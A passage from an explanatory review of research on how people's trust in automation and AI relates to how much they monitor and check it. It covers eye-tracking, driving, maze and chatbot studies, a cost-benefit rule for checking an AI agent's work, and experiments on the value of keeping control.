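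Competing tasks also affect gaze. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which people spent less time looking at an automated task when they had more to do, although their trust stayed the same. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people with a higher workload looked less and also trusted less. Someone who used looking to measure distrust would have wrongly concluded that trust rose in both experiments.

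Even so, some researchers use gaze to measure trust, assuming that more monitoring means less trust. Under that assumption, they can't identify anyone who trusts a system and watches it closely. To find out whether such people exist, researchers have to measure trust and watching separately.

### The pasteurizer experiments

The best-known evidence that trust reduces watching comes from two experiments Muir and Moray reported in 1996, in which people supervised a simulated milk pasteurization plant. The operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. They also watched the automation less when they trusted it more.

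Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of a component, such as a pump, spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components. Similarly, a shop owner who catches the agent misreading handwritten receipts may lose some confidence in how it reads printed ones, but not in its arithmetic.

The experiments were small, and each correlation comes from six operators. Patton lists a correlation of −0.41 between trust and monitoring, but with so few people, the true correlation across operators could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.6. The two correlations between trust and use were 0.71 and −0.16. The experiments give better evidence of how the same operators behaved when the plant changed, because each operator worked under many conditions.

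FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one replication attempt, published in 2021, and classes it as failed. That attempt didn't test the link between trust and monitoring, so its failure isn't evidence against the link.

Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, appears to describe the same replication in more detail. Twelve male students at a Japanese university ran a reprogrammed version of the plant. Milk flowed from a vat through a heater, and the students had to keep it between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius. Hotter milk burned and went to waste, while cooler milk returned to the vat. The students controlled the heater by hand but could leave the pump to an automatic controller. In some sessions, the pump ran 10% too fast or varied at random, and in some its display had similar errors.

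The finding that failed to replicate concerned how trust develops. In the original experiments, the best predictor of trust was at first faith (an expectation that the machine will cope with future situations), then dependability and finally predictability. In the replication, it was dependability throughout. Lee recorded trust, the amount of milk successfully pasteurized, adjustments made by hand and time in automatic mode, but not how much the students watched the plant. The replication therefore neither confirms nor refutes the inverse relation between trust and monitoring.

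The replication retested the link between trust and use and found a correlation of 0.31. This was based on 324 runs of the plant, but the runs came from only nine students, after Lee excluded three who let the vat run out of control. Three of the nine always used the automatic pump and three always worked by hand, so the correlation largely reflects differences between a few people with fixed habits. With nine people, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

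The students kept the pump in automatic mode about 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original experiments. Lee suggests that automation has become more familiar since the 1980s, and that the students may have lacked confidence in running the pump themselves. In interviews, the students said the task was hard and they expected better scores from automatic mode. This fits Patton's finding that people weigh their trust in a system against their confidence in themselves.

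### Later eye-tracking studies

Patton averaged four correlations between trust and monitoring and got −0.14. One of the four was positive, at 0.35, and came from an experiment in which people could open extra information before deciding whether to accept the automation's advice. Patton argues that opening this information takes more effort than a glance and may be a different kind of behaviour. Without that correlation, the average is −0.31, which would make trust a better predictor of monitoring than of use.

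Clicking and glancing do differ, but −0.31 isn't a secure estimate. The three remaining correlations come from two articles, one with 35 people and the pasteurizer study with six. Weighting all four correlations by the number of people gives an average close to zero. The result therefore depends heavily on whether opening extra information counts as monitoring, which it clearly does for someone who checks an AI agent's work.

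The relation may also depend on what people trust about a system. Researchers often distinguish between trust in a system's performance (how well it does the job), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers meant it to do). *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that measured how often people looked at a task the automation was helping them with. People who trusted the automation's performance more looked at the task less often. Trust in its process or purpose showed no such relation.

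This makes sense if people watch a system to catch its mistakes. A shop owner who expects very few errors has less to gain from opening receipts. An owner who believes the agent's developers meant well still doesn't know how many receipts are in the wrong category. Three experiments may still be too few to detect a weak relation with the other two kinds of trust.

In a later experiment, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025, *Automation to Autonomy*) had 75 people do a tracking task while monitoring a system, with help from a signalling aid that was 70% reliable. Over three sessions, they looked at the monitoring task less and their trust in the aid's performance rose, but their trust in its process and purpose didn't. Calling the aid "automation" to some people and "autonomy" to others made no difference to this pattern.

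Sato, Chancey and Yamani suggest that repeated experience can help people match their trust to what a system can do. But rising trust alone doesn't show that this happened. People have good reason to keep checking an aid that is wrong three times in ten, but some of them may have become complacent.

### Drivers

Driving studies show that trust and watching can also change separately. *Trust rises, attention falls* (Chouchane, 2026) tested 55 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation. At this level, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Before a 15-minute automated drive on a motorway, one group received minimal instruction, another learned mainly what the system could do, and a third learned mainly about its limits.

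Trust rose during the drive in all three groups, and the instruction drivers received did not affect the increase. But learning what the system could do improved drivers' monitoring of its display on two measures. These drivers also took back control faster than those who had learned about the system's limits, though not faster than those with minimal instruction.

A lesson about the system's abilities improved drivers' monitoring without making them trust the system less. This is surprising, since one might expect a warning about the system's limits to improve monitoring instead. Perhaps drivers who knew what the system was supposed to do also knew what to look for. A short explanation of how the agent categorizes receipts might similarly help the shop owner check its work better without trusting it less.

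The same study also gives some support to the usual view. The more a driver's trust grew, the more mind-wandering they reported, while drivers with a more structured pattern of gaze reported less. Mind-wandering matters because a driver can face the road without taking much in. The correlation doesn't show which came first. Growing trust may let the mind wander, but a driver whose mind is wandering may also miss small mistakes that would have kept their trust from growing.

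*Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite relation in 34 people using a simulated car with Level 3 automation, which drives itself in some conditions and asks the driver to take over when necessary. Participants with more trust looked at the displays inside the car sooner, more often and for longer, especially at areas on a tablet.

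These people trusted the car more and watched it more, if looking at a display counts as monitoring. But a driver who looks at a display is also looking away from the road, where many of the car's mistakes would show up first. So the look may be a check on the automation, or a sign that the driver feels safe enough to stop checking the traffic. Cai and colleagues warn that very high trust may reduce attention to the displays that matter most for monitoring. Counting looks at a single area can't show whether a driver is monitoring more overall, because the driver may be watching one part of the system more and another part less.

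### People who use AI at work

Researchers know less about how trust affects checking in office work with AI, where there may be no single display to look at. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week. The workers gave 936 examples of tasks they had used it for and said whether and how they had thought critically about the work.

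Workers who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability to do it reported more. This looks like the pattern in Patton's warehouse experiment, where people used the automation less when they were confident in themselves. Both kinds of confidence seem to matter for using a system and for examining its work.

But critical thinking is broader than monitoring. In this survey it could include setting a goal, writing a better prompt and adapting the output, as well as checking facts. A worker might rewrite a summary to suit a client, for example, without checking it against the original. The answers are also self-reported. Someone who thinks highly of the AI may remember checking less because they did check less, or because they found few mistakes and forgot the checks.

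The tasks differ too. People may be confident in AI mainly when they use it for easy tasks that need little critical thinking anyway, such as polishing an email. To separate the effect of confidence from that of the task, researchers would have to give people the same task, vary their confidence in the AI, and record what they checked.

### Changes within a person and differences between people

Some of the disagreement arises because studies make different comparisons. A study can test whether people who trust a system more watch it less than other people do, or whether a given person watches it less as their own trust grows. The results can differ because people also vary in their habits, their skills and how serious a mistake would be for them.

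Suppose three shop owners use the same agent for three months. Each month they rate their trust in it from 0 to 100 and check some of its receipts:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner A** | Trust 50, checks 30 | Trust 60, checks 25 | Trust 70, checks 20 |
| **Owner B** | Trust 60, checks 50 | Trust 70, checks 45 | Trust 80, checks 40 |
| **Owner C** | Trust 70, checks 30 | Trust 80, checks 25 | Trust 90, checks 20 |

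Every owner checks five fewer receipts each time their trust rises by ten points, so the correlation within each person is −1. But in any single month, the correlation across the three owners is zero, so a researcher who surveyed them only once would conclude that trust has nothing to do with checking. Owner B checks the most receipts despite trusting the agent more than Owner A does, perhaps because Owner B once paid a large fine.

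Treating the table's nine pairs of numbers as if they came from nine different people gives a correlation of −0.28. This figure describes neither the change within each owner nor the difference between owners. Studies that pool many observations from a few people have the same problem, including Lee's replication, with its 324 runs of the pasteurizer.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarizes earlier research showing that trust rises after automation succeeds and falls, much more sharply, after it fails. Two people can therefore reach the same level of trust in different ways. One may have used a system for years without trouble, while the other may have trusted it completely until it made a serious mistake last week. The second person has more reason to watch closely, but both would give the same answer on a trust questionnaire that day.

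Measuring people repeatedly therefore gives a better test, but other things change over time along with trust. Over the three sessions in Sato, Chancey and Yamani's experiment, trust in the aid's performance rose while looking fell. But people also learn when a quick glance is enough, and they get tired or bored. Any of these could reduce looking even if trust had no effect on it.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by making the aid fail at a randomly chosen point for each person. If trust affects watching, people should look more often soon after the failure, when their trust has dropped, and less often as it recovers. If they were looking less only because practice had made frequent looks unnecessary or because they were tired, the failure should make much less difference. But people would also learn from the failure that there are mistakes to find, so they might look more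 often even if they trusted the aid as much as before.

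## When checking a reliable system is worth the cost

How much people watch a system depends only partly on how much they trust it. Checking takes time, and its value depends on how likely a mistake is, how much damage the mistake would do and how easily the person would spot it. Two people who trust an agent equally can therefore have good reasons to check it different amounts. Someone who relies heavily on an agent can have more reason to check it than someone who seldom uses it.

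### The checking rule

On average, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the system has made an error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss that catching it avoids, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose the shop owner also has the agent fill in a sales tax form. There is a 2% chance of an error (p = 0.02), which would lead to a $500 penalty (L = 500). Looking over the form takes $3 worth of the owner's time (c = 3) and catches 80% of errors (d = 0.8), which the owner can then fix at no further cost. Filling in the form by hand would take $30 worth of time, and we can assume that the owner would make no mistakes. The owner has three options:

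| | Cost of time | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rely without checking** | $0 | 0.02 × $500 = $10 | $10 |
| **Rely and check** | $3 | 0.02 × 0.2 × $500 = $2 | $5 |
| **Do it by hand** | $30 | $0 | $30 |

The best policy is to rely on the agent and check its work. The check costs $3 and saves $8.

Checking can also make it sensible to rely on a system that would otherwise be too unreliable. Without a check, filling in the form by hand becomes cheaper than using the agent once the agent's error rate rises above 6%. With a check, the agent stays cheaper until its error rate reaches 27%. Between those rates, the owner should use the agent only if they can check the form. Doing so makes the best use of a mediocre system, although it would count as a lack of trust under Mayer and colleagues' definition.

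This holds only if checking is much cheaper than doing the task. If the only way to check the form were to fill it in again, the check would cost $30, and the owner might as well have filled it in by hand.

### How relying more can make checks worth more

Suppose a new version of the agent makes errors on only 0.5% of forms. A check now saves 0.005 × 0.8 × $500 = $2, less than the $3 it costs, so the owner should stop checking. But the owner may respond to the improvement by giving the agent more important work, such as forms on which a mistake would cost $2,000. A check then saves $8, as it did at the beginning, and is worth making again.

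The owner stopped checking the agent, then started again because they were relying on it for more. A researcher who recorded only the checks and used them as a measure of distrust would wrongly conclude that the owner had lost some trust in the agent.

A good way to check a system is also more worthwhile when the system is used heavily. Suppose a $100 tool displays the agent's work clearly, and the owner can't check the forms without it. At the original error rate, each check saves $5 after subtracting the cost of the owner's time, so the tool pays for itself after 20 forms. That would take ten years for an owner who delegates two forms a year, but only a month for one who delegates 20 a month. The people who rely on a system most may therefore have the strongest practical reason to want a good way to monitor it, and they may have non-financial reasons too.

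### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each check as a way to catch one error, but people also learn from checks when to rely on the system. This helps explain why the shop owner opens a dozen of the six hundred receipts. If every receipt were equally likely to be wrong and every error equally costly, an owner following the rule would check either all of them or none. Checking a dozen will catch few errors, but it can reveal a bad agent. An agent that gets 20% of receipts wrong has only about a 7% chance of getting through a dozen without a mistake, while one that gets 2% wrong has a 78% chance.

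Small samples are much less useful for telling a good system from a very good one. In the original tax example, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 0.75%. At that rate, if checks miss one error in five, the owner would still have a 5% chance of finding no errors in 500 forms. Someone who stops checking after a good month is therefore mostly guessing that the error rate is low enough. Early checks are also worth more than the rule suggests, because what the owner learns from them applies to all later forms.

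Errors may also be correlated. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent has misunderstood how to categorize one supplier's invoices, which would put all 100 of them in the wrong category at a cost of $5 each. Opening a single invoice could reveal the misunderstanding and save the whole $500. Considering each invoice separately misses this, and values a check at only 0.02 × 0.8 × $5 = 8 cents. After the first few invoices, opening more adds little.

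A different problem arises when the checker tends to make the same errors as the system. If the agent misreads a smudged 7 as a 1, a second AI system may well do the same. The second system might catch 80% of errors in general but hardly any of the agent's, and the rule should use only its catch rate for the agent's errors.

Finally, people may not know p, and their impression of it can depend on irrelevant details. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game with several AI agents. They saw a question and the beginning of an agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look up the answer later, which scored zero. When an agent sometimes opened with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", participants rated it more competent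 and relied on it slightly more (by 1.7% on average).

Some differences were larger than the average, with reliance varying by about 30% depending on how participants' view of the agent's competence changed. Participants also relied less on a moderately confident statement if the agent was usually very confident than if it was usually unsure. That may be reasonable, since lower confidence than usual could be a warning. The points didn't affect anyone's pay, so people might be more careful when a wrong answer has consequences for them.

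### How often to look at a changing system

Someone in charge of a machine has to decide whether to check it and how often. John Senders, who found that people look more at fast-changing signals, started from the sampling theorem in engineering. According to the theorem, reconstructing a varying signal from separate measurements requires measuring it at least twice in each cycle of its fastest component. If a pointer's fastest swings take two seconds, an observer needs to look at it about once a second. Senders predicted that people would look at dials at roughly this rate.

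*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes an early experiment in which five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key when a pointer crossed a threshold. Under the theorem, looks per second should rise by 2 for every extra hertz (cycle per second) in the signal. The students' looks rose by 2.44, but in later experiments with six dials and five high school students, the increase was only 0.61.

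According to the line fitted to those later results, the students looked at the slowest dial about 0.2 times a second, three times as often as they needed to. They looked at the fastest dial about 0.47 times a second, half as often as the theorem requires. Senders thought the students may have forgotten what the slow dials showed and had to look again.

The theorem also assumes that people look at regular intervals, whatever they see. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), a report for NASA, proposed that the time until the next look depends on what the last one showed. A pointer close to the danger line deserves another look sooner than one in the middle of its range. The researchers couldn't test this properly because they had no way to record eye movements and pointer positions together.

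Eisma and colleagues had 86 students watch videos of six dials while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 2,000 times a second. The overall results were close to those of Senders, and the chance that a student looked at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed. The shop owner would do something similar by opening the receipts that the agent has marked as hard to read. This directs the checks to where p is highest and may catch more errors than opening the same number at random.

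A model by Jaime Carbonell, which Eisma and colleagues also describe, comes even closer to the checking rule. Each instrument has a risk that combines how bad it would be to let it exceed its limit with the chance that it will, which grows with the time since the last look. The operator should look at the instrument with the highest risk. The other instruments have to wait while the operator looks at one, so c depends on what else needs attention.

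Both p and L matter in this model, so it is hard to tell from someone's gaze which is high. In a study of 40 pilots, Paul Fitts and colleagues interpreted frequent looks at a cockpit instrument as a sign that it was important. Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked at those instruments because their pointers moved quickly. Nobody could settle the question, because Fitts and colleagues hadn't recorded what the instruments showed.

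For faults that start at some point and then persist, even a very reliable system needs an occasional look. Suppose the agent sorts receipts all year and has a 2% chance each week of developing a fault that costs $75 a week until someone notices. A check costs $3 and always finds the fault. If the owner checks every T weeks, a fault lasts for T/2 weeks on average, so the weekly cost of checks and faults together is approximately

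3/T + 0.02 × 75 × T/2

This is lowest when T is 2, so the owner should check every two weeks. If faults become four times rarer, at 0.5% a week, the best interval only doubles, to four weeks.

### Judging complacency

Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that we can't call people complacent without working out how often they should look. Someone with several instruments to watch will miss some failures even on the best possible schedule, because they can't look at everything at once. A missed failure therefore doesn't show that they looked too little. They write that calling behaviour complacent means blaming the operator "for failure to detect signals", in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article about safety investigations.

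The tax form example supports their argument. When the agent makes errors on 0.5% of forms and a mistake costs $500, the best policy is not to check. An owner who follows it will miss every error without being complacent. When a mistake costs $2,000, an owner who checks every other form misses only 60% of the errors, but is checking too little.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) developed a monitoring standard for a flight simulation in which people did several tasks, one of them automated. Their model, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention. They applied it to data from an earlier experiment whose participants had seemed complacent. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it at a higher cost than the model's recommended strategy. But their monitoring became more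 efficient over time, which doesn't fit the idea that a long run of good performance had made them complacent.

The best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the checking rule and in the weekly example, a more reliable system should be checked less often. The difference may be that a glance in a simulator is such a small burden, compared with a missed failure, that frequent checks are worthwhile at any of the reliability levels in the experiment. If so, the result wouldn't apply to the shop owner, who needs much longer to check a form.

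The best rate of checking also depends on whose losses count. A clerk whose employer pays by the form may lose nothing when a customer receives a penalty. L is then close to zero for the clerk, which makes checking a waste of the clerk's time, but it is $500 for the customer. An investigator could reasonably say that the clerk checks too little. The clerk may already know how often the system fails, though, so the remedy would be to change how the employer pays.

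### Experiments with mazes

The checking rule describes what people should do. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on whether people do respond to costs and benefits, with 731 participants recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, while people working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time.

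In some versions, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When its suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the path. Without a path, they could check it only by solving the maze, which took longer in larger mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions, which they call overreliance.

The table shows the main results as estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points. A positive number means people accepted more wrong suggestions in the first condition than in the second. An interval that includes zero means the difference isn't clear.

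| First condition | Second condition | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, no path | Easy maze, no path | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Easy maze, no path | Easy maze, highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Medium maze, no path | Medium maze, highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Hard maze, no path | Hard maze, highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Medium maze, written path | Medium maze, highlighted path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
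| Hard maze, written path | Hard maze, highlighted path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Hard maze, 1 cent per correct answer | Hard maze, 50 cents per correct answer | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

People accepted more wrong suggestions when checking was harder. The highlighted path made no difference in the easy mazes, where people could quickly find the exit themselves, but it helped in the hard ones, where it saved them a lot of work. A path written out in words ("left, up, right...") was no better than none, probably because following it through the maze was tedious. The researchers had expected the highlighted path to help in the medium mazes too, but the evidence there was inconclusive.

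Two more versions made mistakes even easier to see. In one, the highlighted path stopped at the wall, and in the other it turned blue after passing through the wall. None of the 15 people who saw the blue path accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of accepting them could still be a few per cent.

These results don't show that people weigh whether to check. The highlighted and blue paths made errors easier to notice and reduced the effort of looking for them, so they changed both d and c. Someone who sees a bright blue line coming out of a wall may reject the suggestion without having decided to check it.

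The experiment with bonuses is better evidence that people choose whether to check, because it changed only what they gained from a correct answer. Each of the 114 participants did half the mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a perfect check is worth at most a fifth of a cent with the smaller bonus and 10 cents with the larger one. Participants in most of the other experiments earned $4 for 20 minutes. At that rate, 10 cents pays for 30 seconds of checking, and a fifth of a cent pays for less than a second. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, as the checking rule predicts.

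Money wasn't their only motive, because the people who saw the blue path received no bonus and still rejected every wrong suggestion. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes. L includes more than the bonus for people who like getting the right answer.

The fifth experiment measured how much people would pay for the AI's explanations. The 76 participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with the AI's path also shown, either highlighted or in writing, for fewer credits. The number of credits offered with the path changed after each choice until it was clear how many each person would give up to see it. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (roughly 2 cents) per maze for a highlighted path than for a written one.

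This method could be useful for studying the wish to monitor. People can agree that they wish for a good way to monitor a robot without giving anything up, while these participants had to accept lower pay. But the path also helped them solve the maze, so they weren't giving up pay only for a way to check. An experimenter could separate these two uses by offering to show the path only after people had chosen an exit, when they could use it to confirm or change their answer.

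The mazes suited checking because a wrong path always went through a wall. Real AI systems can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Checking may also take too long at work. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. One careful test of the tool would serve thousands of patients, though it wouldn't catch a mistake about a particular one.

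### Checking the output of language models

Text from a language model can take a lot of work to check because a single answer may contain many claims, some of which need a separate search. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how people deal with this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They gave 77 people a chatbot based on GPT-4 and inserted plausible errors into its answers. Participants ranked items by importance for survival, summarized an article and planned a trip, while a browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting.

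People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit what they had pasted. Those who let many through often skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answers. Some hesitated over a wrong answer and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the answer anyway. Asking the chatbot takes about the least effort of any check, but it may catch few errors because the second answer can repeat the mistake in the first.

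The study doesn't show that these habits caused people to miss errors. For example, someone who knows a lot about survival may both edit more and spot more mistakes. The time limits were also tight enough that participants needed the chatbot's help to finish, and checking its answers left less time for the task. Accepting some answers unchecked may therefore have been sensible.

In the three tasks, people could check the survival items with common sense and the summary against the article in front of them, but they had to search online to verify the trip. These checks probably took different amounts of effort, but the tasks also differed in many other ways, so comparing them wouldn't isolate its effect. A better test would give everyone the same task with the same errors and vary only how long it takes to check a claim. For example, half the participants could get links to the exact passage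 that supports each claim, and the other half could get links to whole documents.

### Relying too much or in the wrong cases

Many studies, including the maze experiments, count every accepted wrong answer as overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can lead to contradictions. Suppose the shop owner and the agent each categorize a batch of receipts and disagree on 100 of them. The agent is right on 70 and the owner on 30. The owner rechecks all 100 and follows the agent on 80, but the agent is wrong on 22 of those. On the other 20, the owner keeps their own answer and is wrong 12 times.

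The owner ends up with 66 correct receipts. Most of the mistakes come from accepting the agent's wrong answers, which suggests the owner relied on it too much. But always following the agent would have given 70 correct receipts, which suggests the owner relied on it too little.

Guo and colleagues avoid this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and interprets it perfectly. If each receipt has enough information to show who is right, the ideal decision-maker would follow the agent on 70 of the 100 receipts and get all 100 right.

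The comparison involves four scores:

- **R₀** is the result of always following whichever of the two is better overall. In the example this is the agent, so R₀ is 70.
- **R** is the ideal decision-maker's result, which is 100.
- **Rᵐ** is the best result anyone could get while following the AI as often as this person did. Someone who follows the agent on 80 receipts must accept at least 10 wrong answers, so Rᵐ is 90.
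- **B** is the person's actual result, which is 66.

The most that anyone can gain by choosing case by case is R − R₀, or 30 receipts. Reliance loss is (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀), the part of this gain that a person loses by following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀), the part they lose by following it in the wrong cases. The table gives both for this owner and for two others who face the same 100 disagreements:

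| | Correct receipts | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows the agent 80 times, chooses badly** | 66 | 33% | 80% |
| **Follows the agent 70 times, chooses badly** | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| **Follows the agent 80 times, chooses well** | 86 | 33% | 13% |

The owner in the middle row relies on the agent exactly as much as they should but does no better than someone who always follows it. The owner in the bottom row relies on it too much and still gets 16 more receipts right. Checking can therefore be valuable without changing how much a person relies on a system, because it can change which answers they accept.

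Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three earlier experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help by making people rely on it too much. In the new analysis, people did follow the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little, while following it on the wrong questions hurt it much more.

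In the second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering their opinions. A check by someone much worse than the system at judging the answer has a low d and may even replace correct answers with wrong ones. In the third experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, so predicting first seems to have improved how much they relied on the AI but not when they relied on it.

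The main analysis probably exaggerates discrimination loss. Nearly every case in these experiments was unique, so Guo and colleagues had no similar cases from which to estimate how likely the AI was to be right. As a result, their ideal decision-maker in effect knew the correct answers, which no real person could have worked out from the information available. They also tried a more conservative method that grouped similar cases, and report that it supported their conclusions.

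The framework also assumes that looking at the information takes no time or effort, and that people already have their own opinion about every case. The shop owner has no opinion about most of the six hundred receipts and would have to spend time on each one to form one. When a mistake would cost less than that time is worth, the owner does better to accept some discrimination loss and leave the receipt unopened.

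## Control and responsibility as reasons to want oversight

An owner who opens receipts only when the expected benefit outweighs the effort will leave many unopened. Other owners would open more, though not necessarily because they trust the agent less. Some people like to have the final say in their own affairs, some will have to explain the tax return to an inspector, and others worry about a kind of failure that the agent's good record can't rule out. Any of these motives could make a person want oversight of a system even if checking didn't improve the average result.

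### Control valued for itself

People who keep a decision for themselves often expect to make it better than anyone else would, or to get an outcome they like more. An experimenter has to remove these benefits or measure them separately to show that people also value control for its own sake.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) used a two-part experiment to measure how much people value making a decision themselves, apart from its outcome. In the first part, participants either chose a project and how much effort to put into it, or handed both choices to a partner. More effort cost more but made the project more likely to succeed. Participants stated the lowest effort from the partner at which they would hand over the choices. At that level, keeping the decision and giving it up seemed equally good to them, and each option amounted to a lottery with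 known prizes and chances. In the second part, the same people put a price on these lotteries with no decision attached.

Someone who cared only about the money would give both lotteries the same price. The large majority of participants instead valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them. Overconfidence in their ability can't easily explain this, because success depended on a chosen level of effort, not on skill.

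Most delegation involves skill, so Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a quiz in *The Control Premium*. Participants chose between betting that they would answer one question correctly and betting that a partner would answer a different one correctly. They also estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. If they had always picked the bet they thought likelier to pay, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from these bets to keep control.

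An earlier working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) describes the method in more detail and gives somewhat different figures. Participants looked at each question for 15 seconds before estimating the chance of a correct answer. To reward honest estimates, the computer drew a random percentage. If it was below the participant's estimate, a $20 prize depended on a correct answer to the quiz question. Otherwise, the prize depended on a lottery with that percentage chance of winning. An exaggerated estimate could leave the participant with the worse of the two gambles. Participants learned about the bets only after giving their estimates, so they had no reason to inflate them to justify betting on themselves.

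Across the whole sample, people with accurate beliefs who wanted the most money would have bet on themselves half the time. The table shows what participants did and what their own estimates implied they should do:

| Choices | Bet on themselves | Implied by their estimates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All choices** | 59.9% | 56.3% | 3.6 points |
| **Estimates within 10 points of each other** | 65.8% | 53.8% | 12.0 points |
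| **All choices, with detailed information about the partner** | 59.7% | 59.3% | 0.4 points |

Overconfidence accounts for about two thirds of the excess over 50%, and the preference for control accounts for the rest. People gave up the likelier bet for control mostly when their two estimates were close. When the estimates differed by more than 20 points, they almost always took the likelier bet.

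People also know less about a partner than about themselves, and many dislike betting on odds they can't judge. To test this explanation, the researchers gave one group of 26 the partner's score on an earlier quiz, the partner's own estimate, and the share of past participants who had answered the question correctly. The gap almost disappeared in this group. Owens and colleagues still think control matters separately. They note that a few people who often bet on their partner at a cost lowered the total, while the average individual premium was higher in this group than in the others. With so few people, it is hard to tell whether Owens and colleagues are right.

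Under a cautious scoring method, 18 of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule would pay to keep control, 6 would pay to give it up, and 45 would do neither. Under a less cautious method, 45 of 68 would pay to keep control. The experiment therefore suggests that some people have a taste for control, but it provides weaker evidence than Bartling and colleagues' study that most people do.

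Neither experiment offered a way to monitor anyone. Participants kept control by doing the work themselves. The shop owner could instead let the agent sort the receipts but keep the power to change the result, which takes less work. People who value control may accept this as a substitute, and experiments that let people alter an algorithm's output test whether they do.

### AI systems as delegates

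If people keep decisions mainly because they value control, they should be reluctant to delegate to other people as well as to machines. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) compared each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and to a human, in one experiment on hiring and another on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the delegates performed better, but were more willing to delegate to the AI. The paper suggests that reluctance to use algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for autonomy.

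Their comparison does make a special distrust of machines an unlikely cause. But overconfident people would also underuse every delegate, and people who are told that a delegate is better may not believe it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who received new evidence about an AI's accuracy changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as probability theory prescribes. Those with stronger beliefs in the AI's accuracy were also much more likely to delegate to it. Some of what looks like a desire for control may therefore be remaining doubt about the delegate's ability. Experimenters could test this by asking people, just before they decide whether to delegate, how well they expect each delegate to do, as Owens and colleagues did with the quiz.

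People's willingness to delegate also depends on the kind of algorithm. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of research on choosing between lotteries, reports that most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that tried to work out what they themselves would choose. A general taste for control wouldn't explain this difference, since it would make people reluctant to use either algorithm. Perhaps people mind giving up a decision less when they know the rule that will decide it, or perhaps they doubted that software could work out their preferences.

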